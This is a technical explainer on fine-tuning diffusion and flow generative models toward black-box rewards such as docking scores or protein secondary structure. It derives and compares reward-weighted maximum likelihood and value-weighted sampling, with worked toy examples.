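# Fine-tuning generative models on black-box rewards: reward-weighted maximum likelihood and value-weighted sampling compared

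## What is being optimised, and why is there no reward gradient?

A generative model is a neural network trained on a large collection of examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as photographs, protein sequences or small molecules. Many uses require outputs that have a specific property as well as being realistic. A chemist looking for a drug, for example, wants molecules that bind to one particular protein, and most realistic molecules do not. Several families of methods therefore start from a trained model, called the reference model, and steer it towards outputs with a high reward, which is a number that a scoring procedure assigns to a complete output. Many of the scoring procedures that scientists care about are black boxes, which means that they take a finished molecule or protein and return a score without indicating which change would raise it.

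Two methods suit this situation. Reward-weighted maximum likelihood retrains the model on its own samples, giving more weight to those that score highly. Value-weighted sampling leaves the model unchanged and, during generation, favours partial outputs that are expected to score well. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) derives both methods from a single target distribution.

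### How a diffusion model generates

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in T steps. The standard version, from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), uses T = 1,000.

Training begins in the opposite direction. Take a training image x_0, which to the computer is a long list of numbers. At each step a fixed rule shrinks the numbers a little and adds a little Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, until at x_T practically nothing of the image remains. Many small doses of Gaussian noise add up to one large dose, so the program can skip the intermediate steps and produce the noisy version at any level t directly:

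x_t = √s_t · x_0 + √(1 − s_t) · ε

Here ε is a random draw of noise and s_t is the fraction of the original signal's variance that remains at step t. With Ho and colleagues' settings, s_t falls from 0.9999 at the first step to about 0.00004 at the last. The network takes x_t and t and predicts ε, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error. Each round uses a new image, a new t and new noise. *Generative Models* (2026) emphasises that the network predicts all the noise in x_t, not just the small amount added at step t.

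Generating samples requires the distribution of x_{t−1} given x_t, which Bayes' rule expresses through the unknown densities of noisy data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how training can still approximate this distribution. During training x_0 is known, and the distribution of x_{t−1} given both x_t and x_0 is a Gaussian with an explicit formula. A network that matches these Gaussians on average over the data also comes as close as it can to the unknown distribution, because the two objectives differ only by a constant. Matching the Gaussians' means then amounts to predicting ε, with a weight for each noise level. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights and got better images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the Fréchet inception distance (a measure of image quality where lower is better) fell from 13.51 to 3.17, though the bound on the likelihood became slightly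 worse.

To generate, the program draws x_T as pure noise and applies the same update T times:

x_{t−1} = [x_t − β_t / √(1 − s_t) · ε̂(x_t, t)] / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t · z

The update subtracts a portion of the predicted noise ε̂, rescales the result, and adds fresh noise z. Here β_t is the variance of the noise that the forward process added at step t, and σ_t sets the size of the fresh noise, which is zero at the last step. Each denoising step is therefore a random draw from a Gaussian, written p_pre(x_{t−1} | x_t), whose mean the network supplies. Running all the steps produces a finished output x_0, whose distribution is written p_pre(x_0), or simply p_pre(x). Because of the fresh noise, the same half-finished x_t can lead to many different outputs with different rewards.

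Solving the first formula for x_0 turns a guess at ε into a guess at the finished output. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy x_t, and the guess that minimises squared error is their average, which is blurry early in generation.

The number of denoising steps varies between models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*, used 50 for the image model Stable Diffusion, 1,000 for a molecule model and 128 for a DNA model. The DNA model is a discrete diffusion model, in which noise replaces letters with a mask symbol and a denoising step reveals some of them. Flow models, which generate data by continuously transforming noise, are closely related. The target distribution below depends on the model only through p_pre(x), so it applies to all of these models.

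### Rewards that return no gradient

The gradient of a reward lists how fast the reward would change if each number in the output changed slightly. When the reward is a neural network that scores images, as is common in computer vision, calculus gives the gradient with little computation. In molecular design, the gradient is often unavailable, for reasons that vary by reward.

Docking programs such as AutoDock Vina and QuickVina 2 estimate how tightly a small molecule would bind in a pocket of a protein. They try many positions and orientations of the molecule and report the best score they find. A designer deciding whether to swap a nitrogen for a carbon or add a ring can't use a derivative of the score, because each change produces a different molecule. Li and colleagues used QuickVina 2 scores against four target proteins as rewards, along with two standard indices from chemistry software,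 one for drug-likeness and one for ease of synthesis. They class all of these, as well as image compressibility, as non-differentiable.

Rule-based labels also give no useful gradient, but for a different reason. In *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded proteins for containing β-sheets, a type of local fold that made up only about 5 per cent of their reference model's median output. A network called ESMFold predicted the three-dimensional structure of each generated sequence. A program called DSSP then labelled the secondary structure of each amino acid as helix, sheet or coil, and the main part of the reward was the proportion of labels that matched the desired pattern. Because DSSP applies fixed rules about geometry and hydrogen bonds, moving an atom slightly normally leaves the label unchanged,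 so the gradient is zero. At a threshold where the label flips, the gradient does not exist. Neither case gives a direction towards more β-sheet. *VARD* (2025), which covers another fine-tuning method, also treats secondary structure as a non-differentiable reward.

With molecular fingerprints, which list the fragments a molecule contains, the gradient breaks earlier in the calculation. Uehara and colleagues note in the 2024 tutorial that a simple neural network on top of fingerprints can predict molecular properties accurately. The network is differentiable, but the step from molecule to fingerprint is a lookup, so the gradient stops at the fingerprint. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, a second tutorial by Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), adds reward models such as XGBoost to the list. XGBoost combines decision trees, whose output changes in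 steps.

Sequences are hard to optimise with gradients even when the score is smooth. A protein is a string over an alphabet of twenty amino acids, so it cannot have slightly more alanine at position 40. Li and colleagues raise this objection to gradient-based guidance of discrete diffusion models, arguing that adding a continuous gradient to a discrete object has no inherent meaning. However, DRAKES, a method included in Su and colleagues' experiments, does pass reward gradients through a discrete DNA model when the reward is differentiable.

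Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, point out that some outputs, such as physically impossible molecules, have no well-defined reward at all. This is a more serious problem than a missing gradient. The mathematics that follows assumes that every finished output x the reference model can produce has a reward r(x).

### The objective and the tilted distribution

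Maximising the expected reward alone would put all the probability on whichever output scores highest, however odd it is. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model. For a candidate distribution q over outputs it is

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − α · KL(q ‖ p_pre)

where E_q means the average over outputs drawn from q. The KL divergence is the average, also under q, of log(q(x)/p_pre(x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It becomes infinite if q gives any probability to an output that the reference model never produces. The temperature α sets the price of each nat: a small α makes departure cheap.

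The best q has an explicit form, and a short rearrangement finds it. Write r(x) as α · log exp(r(x)/α) and collect everything under one average:

J(q) = −α · E_q[ log( q(x) / (p_pre(x) · exp(r(x)/α)) ) ]

The product in the denominator is positive but does not sum to one. Let Z be its total over all outputs, and let p_tilt be the distribution that results from dividing by Z:

p_tilt(x) = p_pre(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z

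Substituting gives J(q) = α · log Z − α · KL(q ‖ p_tilt). The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when q equals p_tilt. So the tilted distribution is the unique maximiser, and the maximum of J is α · log Z.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the reference model can produce only three outputs, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At temperature α = 0.5, the factors exp(r/α) are 1, 7.39 and 54.6. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.900, 0.665 and 0.546, which sum to Z = 2.111. Dividing by Z gives the third row of the table. The other rows repeat the calculation at a higher and a lower temperature.

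| Distribution | P(reward 0) | P(reward 1) | P(reward 2) | Mean reward | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Tilted, α = 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Tilted, α = 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Tilted, α = 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 1.81 | 3.67 |

At α = 0.5, the rarest output becomes about 26 times as likely, but the most common one remains the most probable. The expected reward is 0.83 and the KL divergence is 0.92 nats, so the objective is 0.83 − 0.5 × 0.92, or about 0.37, compared with 0.11 for the unchanged model. Always producing the best output gives a reward of 2 but a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, so the objective falls to about −0.30. The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and KL(p_pre ‖ p_tilt) is 0.53 nats rather than 0.92.

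By the formula, outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities in the tilted distribution, so the reference model still determines which of them is more natural. An output that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward. If the reward is the log-probability that an output carries some label, and α = 1, the tilted distribution is exactly what Bayes' rule gives for outputs with that label. Uehara and colleagues' 2025 tutorial uses this to treat conditional generation (for the label "enzyme", say) as a reward problem.

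Z is easy to compute for three outputs but not for images or proteins, because the sum runs over every possible output. Rejection sampling avoids Z by drawing outputs from the reference model and keeping each with probability exp((r − r_max)/α), where r_max is the highest possible reward. This samples the target distribution exactly, but it discards 96 of every 100 draws in the toy case, and more when good outputs are rarer. Steering generation while it is under way avoids much of that waste, provided we can tell which partial outputs are promising.

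### The value of a half-finished output

The reward applies only to finished outputs, so a partly denoised x_t needs a score of its own. The soft value function supplies it:

v_t(x_t) = α · log E[ exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t ]

The average is over all the ways the reference model might complete x_t. The exponential gives high-reward completions more weight than a plain average would, and a smaller α increases that weight. At t = 0 there is nothing left to complete, so v_0 = r.

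Averaging over completions can go one step at a time: average over the next state first, then over what follows from it. That gives the recursion

exp(v_t(x_t)/α) = E[ exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) | x_t ]

where x_{t−1} comes from one ordinary denoising step. Reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose sequences of actions for reward, has a name for this relation, the soft Bellman equation. The same field speaks of a "policy", a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. In a diffusion model the situation is x_t, the action is the choice of x_{t−1}, and the policy is the denoising step.

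The soft-optimal policy is the reference model's own step, reweighted by value:

p_soft(x_{t−1} | x_t) = p_pre(x_{t−1} | x_t) · exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) / exp(v_t(x_t)/α)

By the recursion, the denominator is exactly what makes these probabilities sum to one.

Running this policy from start to finish produces the tilted distribution because the intermediate value terms cancel. The probability of a path from x_T to x_0 is the product of its step probabilities. Each step contributes a factor exp(v_{t−1}/α)/exp(v_t/α), and the numerator of one step cancels the denominator of the next. Since v_0 = r(x_0), the product of these factors is exp(r(x_0)/α)/exp(v_T(x_T)/α). Reweighting the draw of the initial noise by value in the same way cancels the remaining denominator, so every path has its original probability times exp(r(x_0)/α)/Z. Summing over the paths that end in a given x_0 gives p_tilt(x_0).

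Suppose the toy case generates its output in two steps from a fixed start. The first step leads to state A with probability 0.8 or state B with probability 0.2. A always leads to the output with reward 0. B leads to the three outputs with probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, so the overall probabilities are still 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At α = 0.5, the value of A is 0. The average of exp(r/α) from B is 6.55, so the value of B is 0.5 × log 6.55 = 0.94, well above its average reward of 0.55. The soft-optimal first step weights A by 0.8 × 1 and B by 0.2 × 6.55, so it picks B with probability 0.62, compared with 0.20 under the reference model. From B, the second step picks the three outputs with probabilities of about 0.08, 0.51 and 0.42. Combining the two steps gives overall probabilities of 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259. This is the tilted distribution again, calculated without a derivative of the reward.

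The same policy also solves a step-by-step version of the objective, in which the penalty is the sum of the KL divergences of the individual steps. This sum measures how far the distribution over whole paths departs from the reference model's, and it is generally larger than the divergence between finished outputs. The two are equal at the optimum because the reweighting factor depends only on where a path ends, so paths to the same output keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. Methods that act on single steps can therefore aim at the same target as the original objective over outputs.

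How early the value becomes informative depends on the reward. *VARD* used 50-step models of proteins and images. The early steps largely determined secondary structure, while aesthetic scores and compressibility depended more on fine detail that emerged late. For the image rewards, training therefore covered only the final ten steps.

The definition of the soft-optimal policy does not give a practical way to sample from it with a real model. Uehara and colleagues name two obstacles in their 2025 tutorial: the exact v_t is unknown, and there are too many possible next states to evaluate and normalise over. Reward-weighted maximum likelihood avoids the first by weighting sampled completions in training by exp(r/α), which equals exp(v_t/α) on average. Value-weighted sampling estimates v_t and uses the estimate during generation, leaving the model frozen.

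### Reward backpropagation and policy gradients

Two other approaches serve as baselines for both methods. One is reward backpropagation, which differentiates the score with respect to the network's weights through all T generation steps. ReFL and DRaFT are well-known versions. Each sample provides detailed information about how to change the model, so learning is fast, but storing the intermediate results of many steps takes a lot of memory. A black-box reward provides no derivatives, so a differentiable approximation of it must be trained first. Uehara and colleagues warn in their 2024 tutorial that collecting the data and finding a suitable model for this approximation can be hard even when the true score is available on demand.

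Policy gradients need only the score. They rest on an identity for the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the network's weights θ:

∇ E[r(x_0)] = E[ r(x_0) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) ]

The derivative on the right is taken of the model's step probabilities, which are Gaussian and easy to differentiate, and the reward is just a number multiplying it. The program generates a batch of outputs, scores them, and raises the probability of the steps that produced each output in proportion to its reward. Because the average is over samples from the current model, the model has to keep generating new ones as it changes. PPO, the most common version in this literature, limits how far one update can move the step probabilities. GRPO, a later variant, scores each sample relative to others in the same group. Su and colleagues consider the dependence on fresh samples a weakness, because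 exploration stays close to what the model already produces. If the objective includes the KL penalty, policy gradients have the same target distribution as the two methods compared here, the tilted one. They also work at α = 0, where the weight exp(r/α) is undefined.

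## How does reward-weighted maximum likelihood retrain the model?

Reward-weighted maximum likelihood keeps a standard training loss and multiplies each sample's share of it by an increasing function of the reward, usually exp(r/α).

### From robot arms to diffusion models

The method is older than diffusion models. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) used it to teach simulated robot arms which motor commands to send. Infinitely many commands produce the same acceleration of the hand, so the reward includes a penalty for departing from a resting command, which singles out one of them. The arm tries commands with some random noise, a formula turns each reward into a positive weight, and the next policy is a weighted least-squares fit to the commands tried. An arm with three joints learned to trace a figure of eight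 after about two hours of real-time training.

Their justification, adapted from earlier work by Dayan and Hinton, is a lower bound. Let w(x) be any positive weight, and let q be the old distribution reweighted by w. Then

log E_new[w] ≥ log E_old[w] + E_q[log p_new(x) − log p_old(x)]

The weighted fit maximizes the last term. Keeping the old policy would make this term zero, so its maximum is at least zero, and a round of exact fitting never lowers the expected weight. The bound holds for every positive weight, so choosing an exponential requires a separate justification.

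Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, gave a reason. They maximised expected reward over policies whose KL divergence from the observed data stays below a fixed bound. The solution is the data distribution multiplied by an exponential and normalised. The exponent is the reward, corrected for the values of the states before and after the action, divided by a temperature. The designer sets the bound in nats, and minimising a convex function then gives the temperature. With the objective in the previous section, the designer instead sets α, which determines the number of nats.

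Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to neural networks in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*. A network can only approximate the ideal policy, so they chose the network with the smallest KL divergence from it, which reduces to maximum likelihood on recorded actions, each weighted by exp((R − V)/β). Here R is the total reward that followed the action, V is the average total reward from that situation, and β is the temperature. They kept β fixed, reused data from earlier policies, and capped the weights because the largest ones made the gradients explode.

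In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) compared reward-weighted regression with their own policy-gradient method on text-to-image generation. They treated a whole image as a single action. Uehara and colleagues instead apply the weighting to each denoising step, a formulation they had not found spelled out in earlier work.

### The derivation in three steps

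The aim is a network p_θ whose denoising steps match the soft-optimal policy p_soft, and which therefore generates the tilted distribution.

**Project the soft-optimal policy onto the network.** Choose θ to minimise the average of

KL(p_soft(· | x_t) ‖ p_θ(· | x_t))

over partly denoised states x_t from some distribution u_t. Any u_t will do in principle, provided it covers every state that matters. With p_soft in first place (the "forward" order), the KL divergence is an average over steps that p_soft would take. Splitting the logarithm gives one term without θ and one term equal to −E_soft[log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)]. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the likelihood of soft-optimal steps.

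**Replace soft-optimal samples by weighted reference samples.** Nobody can sample from p_soft directly, but it equals p_pre times a known ratio, so

E_soft[log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)] = exp(−v_t(x_t)/α) · E_pre[ exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) · log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) ]

The factor in front depends only on x_t. If the network is flexible enough to fit each x_t separately, rescaling the objective at one x_t does not change the optimum there, so Uehara and colleagues drop the factor. A real network has to trade off accuracy between states, and training without the factor favors those of high value, which is a sensible bias. If the states come from the reference model, dropping the factor weights each one in proportion to how often the tilted model would visit it.

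**Replace the unknown value by the observed reward.** The weight exp(v_{t−1}/α) is by definition the average of exp(r(x_0)/α) over the reference model's completions of x_{t−1}. The logarithm it multiplies does not depend on how the completion turns out. A single completion can therefore stand in for the average without changing the expected objective:

maximise E[ exp(r(x_0)/α) · log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) ]

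with x_t from u_t and everything after it from the reference model. The value function has disappeared, and no network needs to learn it.

Weighted counting reproduces the exact results in the toy case of the previous section. Suppose 1,000 samples are drawn from the reference model in exactly their expected proportions, with α = 0.5. State A receives 800 samples, all with reward 0 and weight 1, for a total weight of 800. State B receives 200: 100 with weight 1, 90 with weight 7.39 and 10 with weight 54.6, for a total of 1,311. Fitting the first step to these weights gives B a probability of 1,311/2,111 = 0.62, and the weighted shares of the three outputs from B are 0.08, 0.51 and 0.42. Both results match those from the exact value function. However, the ten samples with the highest weight carry 26 per cent of the total, and a real run of this size could easily have drawn five or fifteen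 of them. Whether the method is practical depends on how much this concentration shrinks the effective sample, which a later section examines.

### The algorithm line by line

Uehara and colleagues turn the last formula into the following loop.

1. Set the network's weights θ to those of the reference model.
2. For each step t, draw m samples of pure noise and denoise them with the current network as far as x_t.
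3. Switch to the reference model, take the step from x_t to x_{t−1}, and let the same model finish the output x_0.
4. Evaluate the black-box reward r(x_0) and compute the weight w = exp(r(x_0)/α).
5. Update θ by a gradient step that reduces the sum of w · ‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, t)‖² / (2σ_t²) over all samples and all t.
6. Return to line 2 with the new θ.

Line 2 is the roll-in, which could use any model because the derivation allows any u_t. The current network is used because it leads to the states that the fine-tuned model will have to handle. A state that the reference model reaches once in a million runs may be common after fine-tuning, and a network trained only on reference paths would fit poorly there.

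The roll-out in line 3, by contrast, must use the reference model, because the soft value function averages over that model's completions. If the current network finished the outputs instead, the rewards would already reflect its improvements, and the update would tilt a distribution that had already been tilted.

The squared error in line 5 is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian step with mean μ_θ and variance σ_t². The gradient passes through the network at only one step and never through the reward. The algorithm keeps only the pair (x_t, x_{t−1}) from each path, although the derivation also permits training on the later pairs, which also come from the reference model. As written, each update requires a separate batch of generations for every t (see the comparison of computation below).

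*A Reward-Directed Diffusion Framework for Generative Design Optimization* (Keramati, Kirchen and colleagues, 2025) uses this algorithm to design aircraft wing profiles and ship hulls. Each wing profile is a list of 192 points. An XGBoost model predicts the profile's ratio of lift to drag, and the reward is this prediction minus a penalty for shapes that cross themselves or leave the permitted range. Subtracting a penalty g from the reward multiplies the training weight by exp(−g/α), so infeasible designs influence training less. The rewards of the generated profiles rose steadily during fine-tuning.

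Since the network predicts noise, the loss needs translating. The reference step is x_{t−1} = μ_pre(x_t, t) + σ_t · z, with fresh noise z. Substituting this, and writing both means in terms of predicted noise, turns line 5 (apart from a factor of one half) into

w · ‖ z − k_t · [ε_pre(x_t, t) − ε_θ(x_t, t)] ‖², with k_t = β_t / (σ_t · √(1 − β_t) · √(1 − s_t))

Here ε_pre and ε_θ are the noise predictions of the reference model and the network being trained. Uehara and colleagues write 1/σ_t² instead of k_t because they use one symbol for two different noise scales, and Keramati and colleagues repeat the error. An implementation should use k_t or compare the means directly. The final step adds no noise, so there is nothing to reweight and the step is omitted.

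The best mean for the network to predict at a given x_t is μ_pre plus σ_t times the weighted average of z. If the weights are equal, that average is zero, and the best prediction is the reference model's. With reward weights, if noise in one direction tends to precede good outputs, the average points in that direction, and the network learns to shift its mean that way.

### Weighting finished outputs instead of steps

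A simpler variant forgets the path and keeps only the finished outputs and their scores. It adds new noise to each output, exactly as in pre-training, and multiplies the usual loss by the weight:

L(θ) = E[ exp(r(x_0)/α) · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² ]

Here ε is the noise that the training program has just added, whereas z above is the noise that the sampler drew during generation. Black and colleagues used this variant, which needs almost no change to existing training code.

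They also objected that the procedure lacks a theoretical justification and optimises the reward only very approximately, because the theory of reward-weighted regression concerns log-likelihoods and the denoising loss is only a bound on the log-likelihood of a finished image. This is correct about the likelihood, but the objection is weaker at the optimum. Weighting samples from p_pre by exp(r/α) gives the same average, up to the constant Z, as sampling from the tilted distribution. The weighted loss is therefore the ordinary pre-training loss on a dataset of tilted outputs, and its minimiser is the denoiser that pre-training on such a dataset would have produced. Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026) build on this fact in *Diffusion Controller* to guarantee that the reward-weighted loss keeps the right minimiser when the penalty is a KL divergence. The objection still applies when training stops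 early or the network fits imperfectly, since a lower loss then need not mean a higher likelihood. The step-by-step version avoids this problem because the likelihood of a Gaussian step is exact.

In the ideal case, the two versions agree. Uehara and colleagues show that the soft-optimal process has the same step probabilities as the reference process when both are read backwards, from output to noise. Adding noise to a tilted output therefore recreates the kind of intermediate states the tilted model would have passed through.

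Flow-matching models use the version that weights finished outputs, because their standard sampler adds no noise during generation, so its steps are deterministic and have no probability distribution to reweight. In the common form, a training example lies on the straight line x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, where t now runs from 0 (data) to 1 (noise). The network learns the velocity u = ε − x_0, and generation follows the learned velocities from noise back to data. With a weight w for each finished output x_0, the loss becomes w · ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − u‖².

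Li, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact solution for any non-negative weight w:

v*(x_t, t) = v_old(x_t, t) + E[ (w/w̄(x_t)) · (u − v_old(x_t, t)) | x_t ]

where v_old belongs to the model that generated the outputs and w̄(x_t) is the average weight of all outputs that could have led to x_t. Suppose two outputs are equally likely, with velocities +1 and −1, so that v_old = 0. If their weights are 3 and 1, then w̄ is 2 and v* is 0.5, the weighted mean of the two velocities. Good outputs attract the flow, and their weights need no reward gradient.

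In their experiments with the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5, measuring the regression error in the predicted clean image instead of the velocity raised the final training reward by 0.34, on a scale where the best runs came close to 1. The choice of noise levels also mattered. Their sampler never evaluated the network at t below 0.43, so drawing t uniformly meant that 43 per cent of the training was on states that never occur during generation.

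### Which outputs to train on

A designer can apply the weights to a fixed dataset, a filtered dataset, or new samples that the model generates as it trains. These three choices lead to different distributions.

With a fixed dataset, the model's distribution approaches the data distribution multiplied by the weight. If the data are samples from the reference model and the weight is exp(r/α), this is the tilted distribution. If the data are molecules from a laboratory's archive, the archive's distribution replaces the reference model's. Uehara and colleagues describe a version that weights an existing dataset by a learned reward. They say it may struggle to produce outputs with higher rewards than those in the data, and that a model that takes prompts also needs a prompt for each example, which can be hard to recover from the output.

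Filtering keeps outputs whose reward r(x_0) is at least a threshold C and weights them equally in training. In the limit, the trained model matches the reference model conditioned on r(x_0) ≥ C, so the outputs that pass keep their relative frequencies regardless of how far their rewards exceed C. Black and colleagues tested this as a variant with weights of 0 and 1, and noted that it is equivalent to repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own best samples.

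Online training alternates between sampling from the current model and fitting to the weighted samples. Black and colleagues classify Lee and colleagues' (2023) earlier method for text-to-image models as a single round of this procedure. Further rounds help because outputs that were rare at first become common enough to learn from. But each round reweights the previous round's distribution, so after k exact rounds the distribution is proportional to p_pre(x) · exp(k · r(x)/α), as if the temperature had been α/k. Ways to limit this drift are discussed below. Uehara and colleagues' algorithm also runs the current network, but only for the roll-in. The reference model generates the completions, so the target distribution does not change between rounds.

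Training can combine data from several rounds. Peng and colleagues keep a buffer of recent experience and treat it as samples from a mixture of past policies. The new policy reweights this mixture toward higher reward. The buffer lets them reuse much of the data that a strictly online method would discard.

### Normalising the weights and subtracting a baseline

Exponential weights can span many orders of magnitude. A reward of 8 at α = 0.01 gives exp(800), which exceeds the largest number that double-precision arithmetic can hold. Subtracting a constant b from every reward solves this. It multiplies every weight by the same factor, exp(−b/α), so the relative weights and the target distribution stay the same. Dividing by the sum of the weights in a batch, as Peters and Schaal did in 2007, has the same effect and also keeps the size of the updates steady.

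A baseline that varies with the situation does change the training. For example, a text-to-image model might be trained on two prompts, one whose images score between 1 and 2 and another whose images score between 5 and 6. At α = 1, the second prompt would receive about 55 times the weight of the first, although its images need no more improvement. Subtracting each prompt's average reward, or normalising within each prompt, balances the prompts' influence on training without changing the target for either. Peng and colleagues found that their situation-dependent baseline was crucial and accounted for a large improvement over the original reward-weighted regression.

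Some flow methods put the weight inside the regression target instead of in front of the squared error. The target becomes v_old + (w/Z − 1) · (u − v_old), where Z is the overall average weight. The exact formula divides by the local average w̄(x_t) instead, but the program has only the average over a group of outputs for the same prompt, which estimates Z. In the example with weights 3 and 1, an overall average of 1 would move the velocity to 1.0 instead of 0.5. Li, Zhao and Zhao prove that this substitution scales the correction by w̄(x_t)/Z but never changes its direction. Estimating the local average from the group would be worse, because for a large image only one output in the group could plausibly have produced a given x_t. The program would then divide that output's weight by itself, and the correction would vanish.

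### How the method approaches a policy gradient

Reward-weighted maximum likelihood looks like supervised learning, and policy gradients look like reinforcement learning, but at a high temperature their first steps coincide. Suppose the samples come from the current model p_θ. The gradient of the weighted log-likelihood, before θ has moved, is

g = E[ exp(r/α) · ∇ log p_θ(x) ]

When α is large compared with the rewards, exp(r/α) is approximately 1 + r/α. This splits g into two parts:

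g ≈ E[ ∇ log p_θ(x) ] + (1/α) · E[ r · ∇ log p_θ(x) ]

The first part is exactly zero because it equals the gradient of the total probability, which is one for every θ. The second part is the policy gradient from the previous section divided by α. The same argument holds for a diffusion path, where log p_θ(x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the steps. If the current model is still the reference model, the KL penalty is at its minimum and has zero gradient, so g also points along the gradient of the full penalised objective.

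The match holds only for the first gradient step after sampling. Once θ has changed, the samples no longer come from p_θ, so the first part is no longer zero and pulls the model back towards the one that generated the batch. A policy gradient has no such pull unless the designer adds one.

At lower temperatures, g is still a policy gradient, but for the reward exp(r/α). Dividing g by the average weight and multiplying by α gives the gradient of α · log E[exp(r/α)], which is approximately the mean reward plus the reward's variance divided by 2α. Lower temperatures therefore favour high variance in the reward as well as a high mean. In the toy case, this quantity is 0.116 at α = 10, close to the mean reward of 0.11. It rises to 0.37 at α = 0.5 because the rare output with reward 2 contributes much more.

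Several recent flow methods start from the policy gradient and arrive at a weighted regression. The policy gradient needs log p_θ(x_0), which is intractable for a flow model, so Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, replace it with the negative flow-matching loss. The result is a regression on the model's own samples, weighted by the advantage (the reward minus a baseline). This replacement is approximate, since the loss gives at best a bound on the log-likelihood. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) similarly analyses DiffusionNFT, a widely used method of this family, as advantage-weighted regression plus a term that keeps the network close to its previous version.

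### Negative weights

Advantage-weighted methods differ from the classical ones because their weights can be negative. An exponential weight is always positive, so even a poor sample pulls the model slightly toward it. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) keeps the advantage's sign, so samples with below-average rewards push the model away. Passaro and colleagues also use advantage weights but call their scheme online reward-weighted regression, so the name doesn't reliably indicate which weights a method uses.

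Using negative weights to push the model away from some samples can help. In a test problem in *GeMPO* (2026), a policy trained with positive weights stayed at an inferior solution, but it escaped when weights down to −0.3 were allowed. Lowering the limit further first improved the results and then made training unstable. When the weight multiplies a squared error, this instability arises because a negative weight makes the loss fall without limit as the error grows, unless positive weights on similar states counteract it.

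Li, Zhao and Zhao find exactly when weights that are linear in the reward become negative. Such weights solve a problem like the one in the previous section, but with a different penalty, the Pearson χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each output's probability. The solution multiplies each output's old probability by 1 + (r − r̄)/α, where r is the output's reward, r̄ is the mean reward and α is the temperature. If α is smaller than the gap between the mean reward and the lowest one, this formula gives some outputs negative probabilities. The correct solution then gives no weight to outputs whose reward is below a threshold τ and a weight of (r − τ)/α to the others, with τ chosen to make the average weight one.

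The toy case shows how much the choice of weight matters. The weights in each row are scaled to average one under the reference model's probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Weighting | Weight at reward 0 | Weight at reward 1 | Weight at reward 2 | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, α = 0.5 | 0.47 | 3.50 | 25.9 | 0.426, 0.315, 0.259 |
| Filter, r ≥ 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0, 0.90, 0.10 |
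| Linear, α = 0.5 | 0.78 | 2.78 | 4.78 | 0.702, 0.250, 0.048 |
| Linear, α = 0.05 | −1.20 | 18.8 | 38.8 | −1.08, 1.69, 0.39 |
| Linear with threshold, α = 0.05 | 0 | 8 | 28 | 0, 0.72, 0.28 |

In a run by Li, Zhao and Zhao with purely linear weights, 86.8 per cent of the training steps violated the condition, and training eventually collapsed. The threshold prevented the collapse, as did a better baseline, which is a constant subtracted from the weights inside the target. Subtracting any constant leaves the expected correction unchanged, because u − v_old averages to zero at each x_t, so the designer can choose the constant that minimises the variance of the updates. That choice stabilised training with exponential, linear and thresholded weights.

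DiffusionNFT uses linear weights without a threshold and did not collapse in the same tests. Its settings correspond to a temperature of five times the standard deviation of the reward within a group of 24 samples. In a group of that size, no sample's reward can be more than √23, or about 4.8, standard deviations below the mean, so none of the weights can imply a negative probability.

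## How does value-weighted sampling steer a frozen model?

Value-weighted sampling approximates the soft-optimal policy at every denoising step by changing only how the program draws that step.

The term "value-weighted sampling" has a narrow and a broad sense. Uehara and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to mean shifting the mean of each denoising step along the gradient of an estimated value function. The reward can still be a black box in this version, because the program differentiates only the estimate, which must therefore be a differentiable model such as a neural network. Later methods compare the values of several candidate states and need no derivatives. In their 2025 tutorial, Uehara and colleagues call the two kinds derivative-based and derivative-free guidance. The broad sense covers both, because they approximate the same soft-optimal policy.

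### The gradient form

The reference model's denoising step is a Gaussian with mean μ_pre and variance σ_t². The soft-optimal policy reweights it by exp(v/α) and is therefore proportional to

exp( v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α − ‖x_{t−1} − μ_pre‖² / (2σ_t²) )

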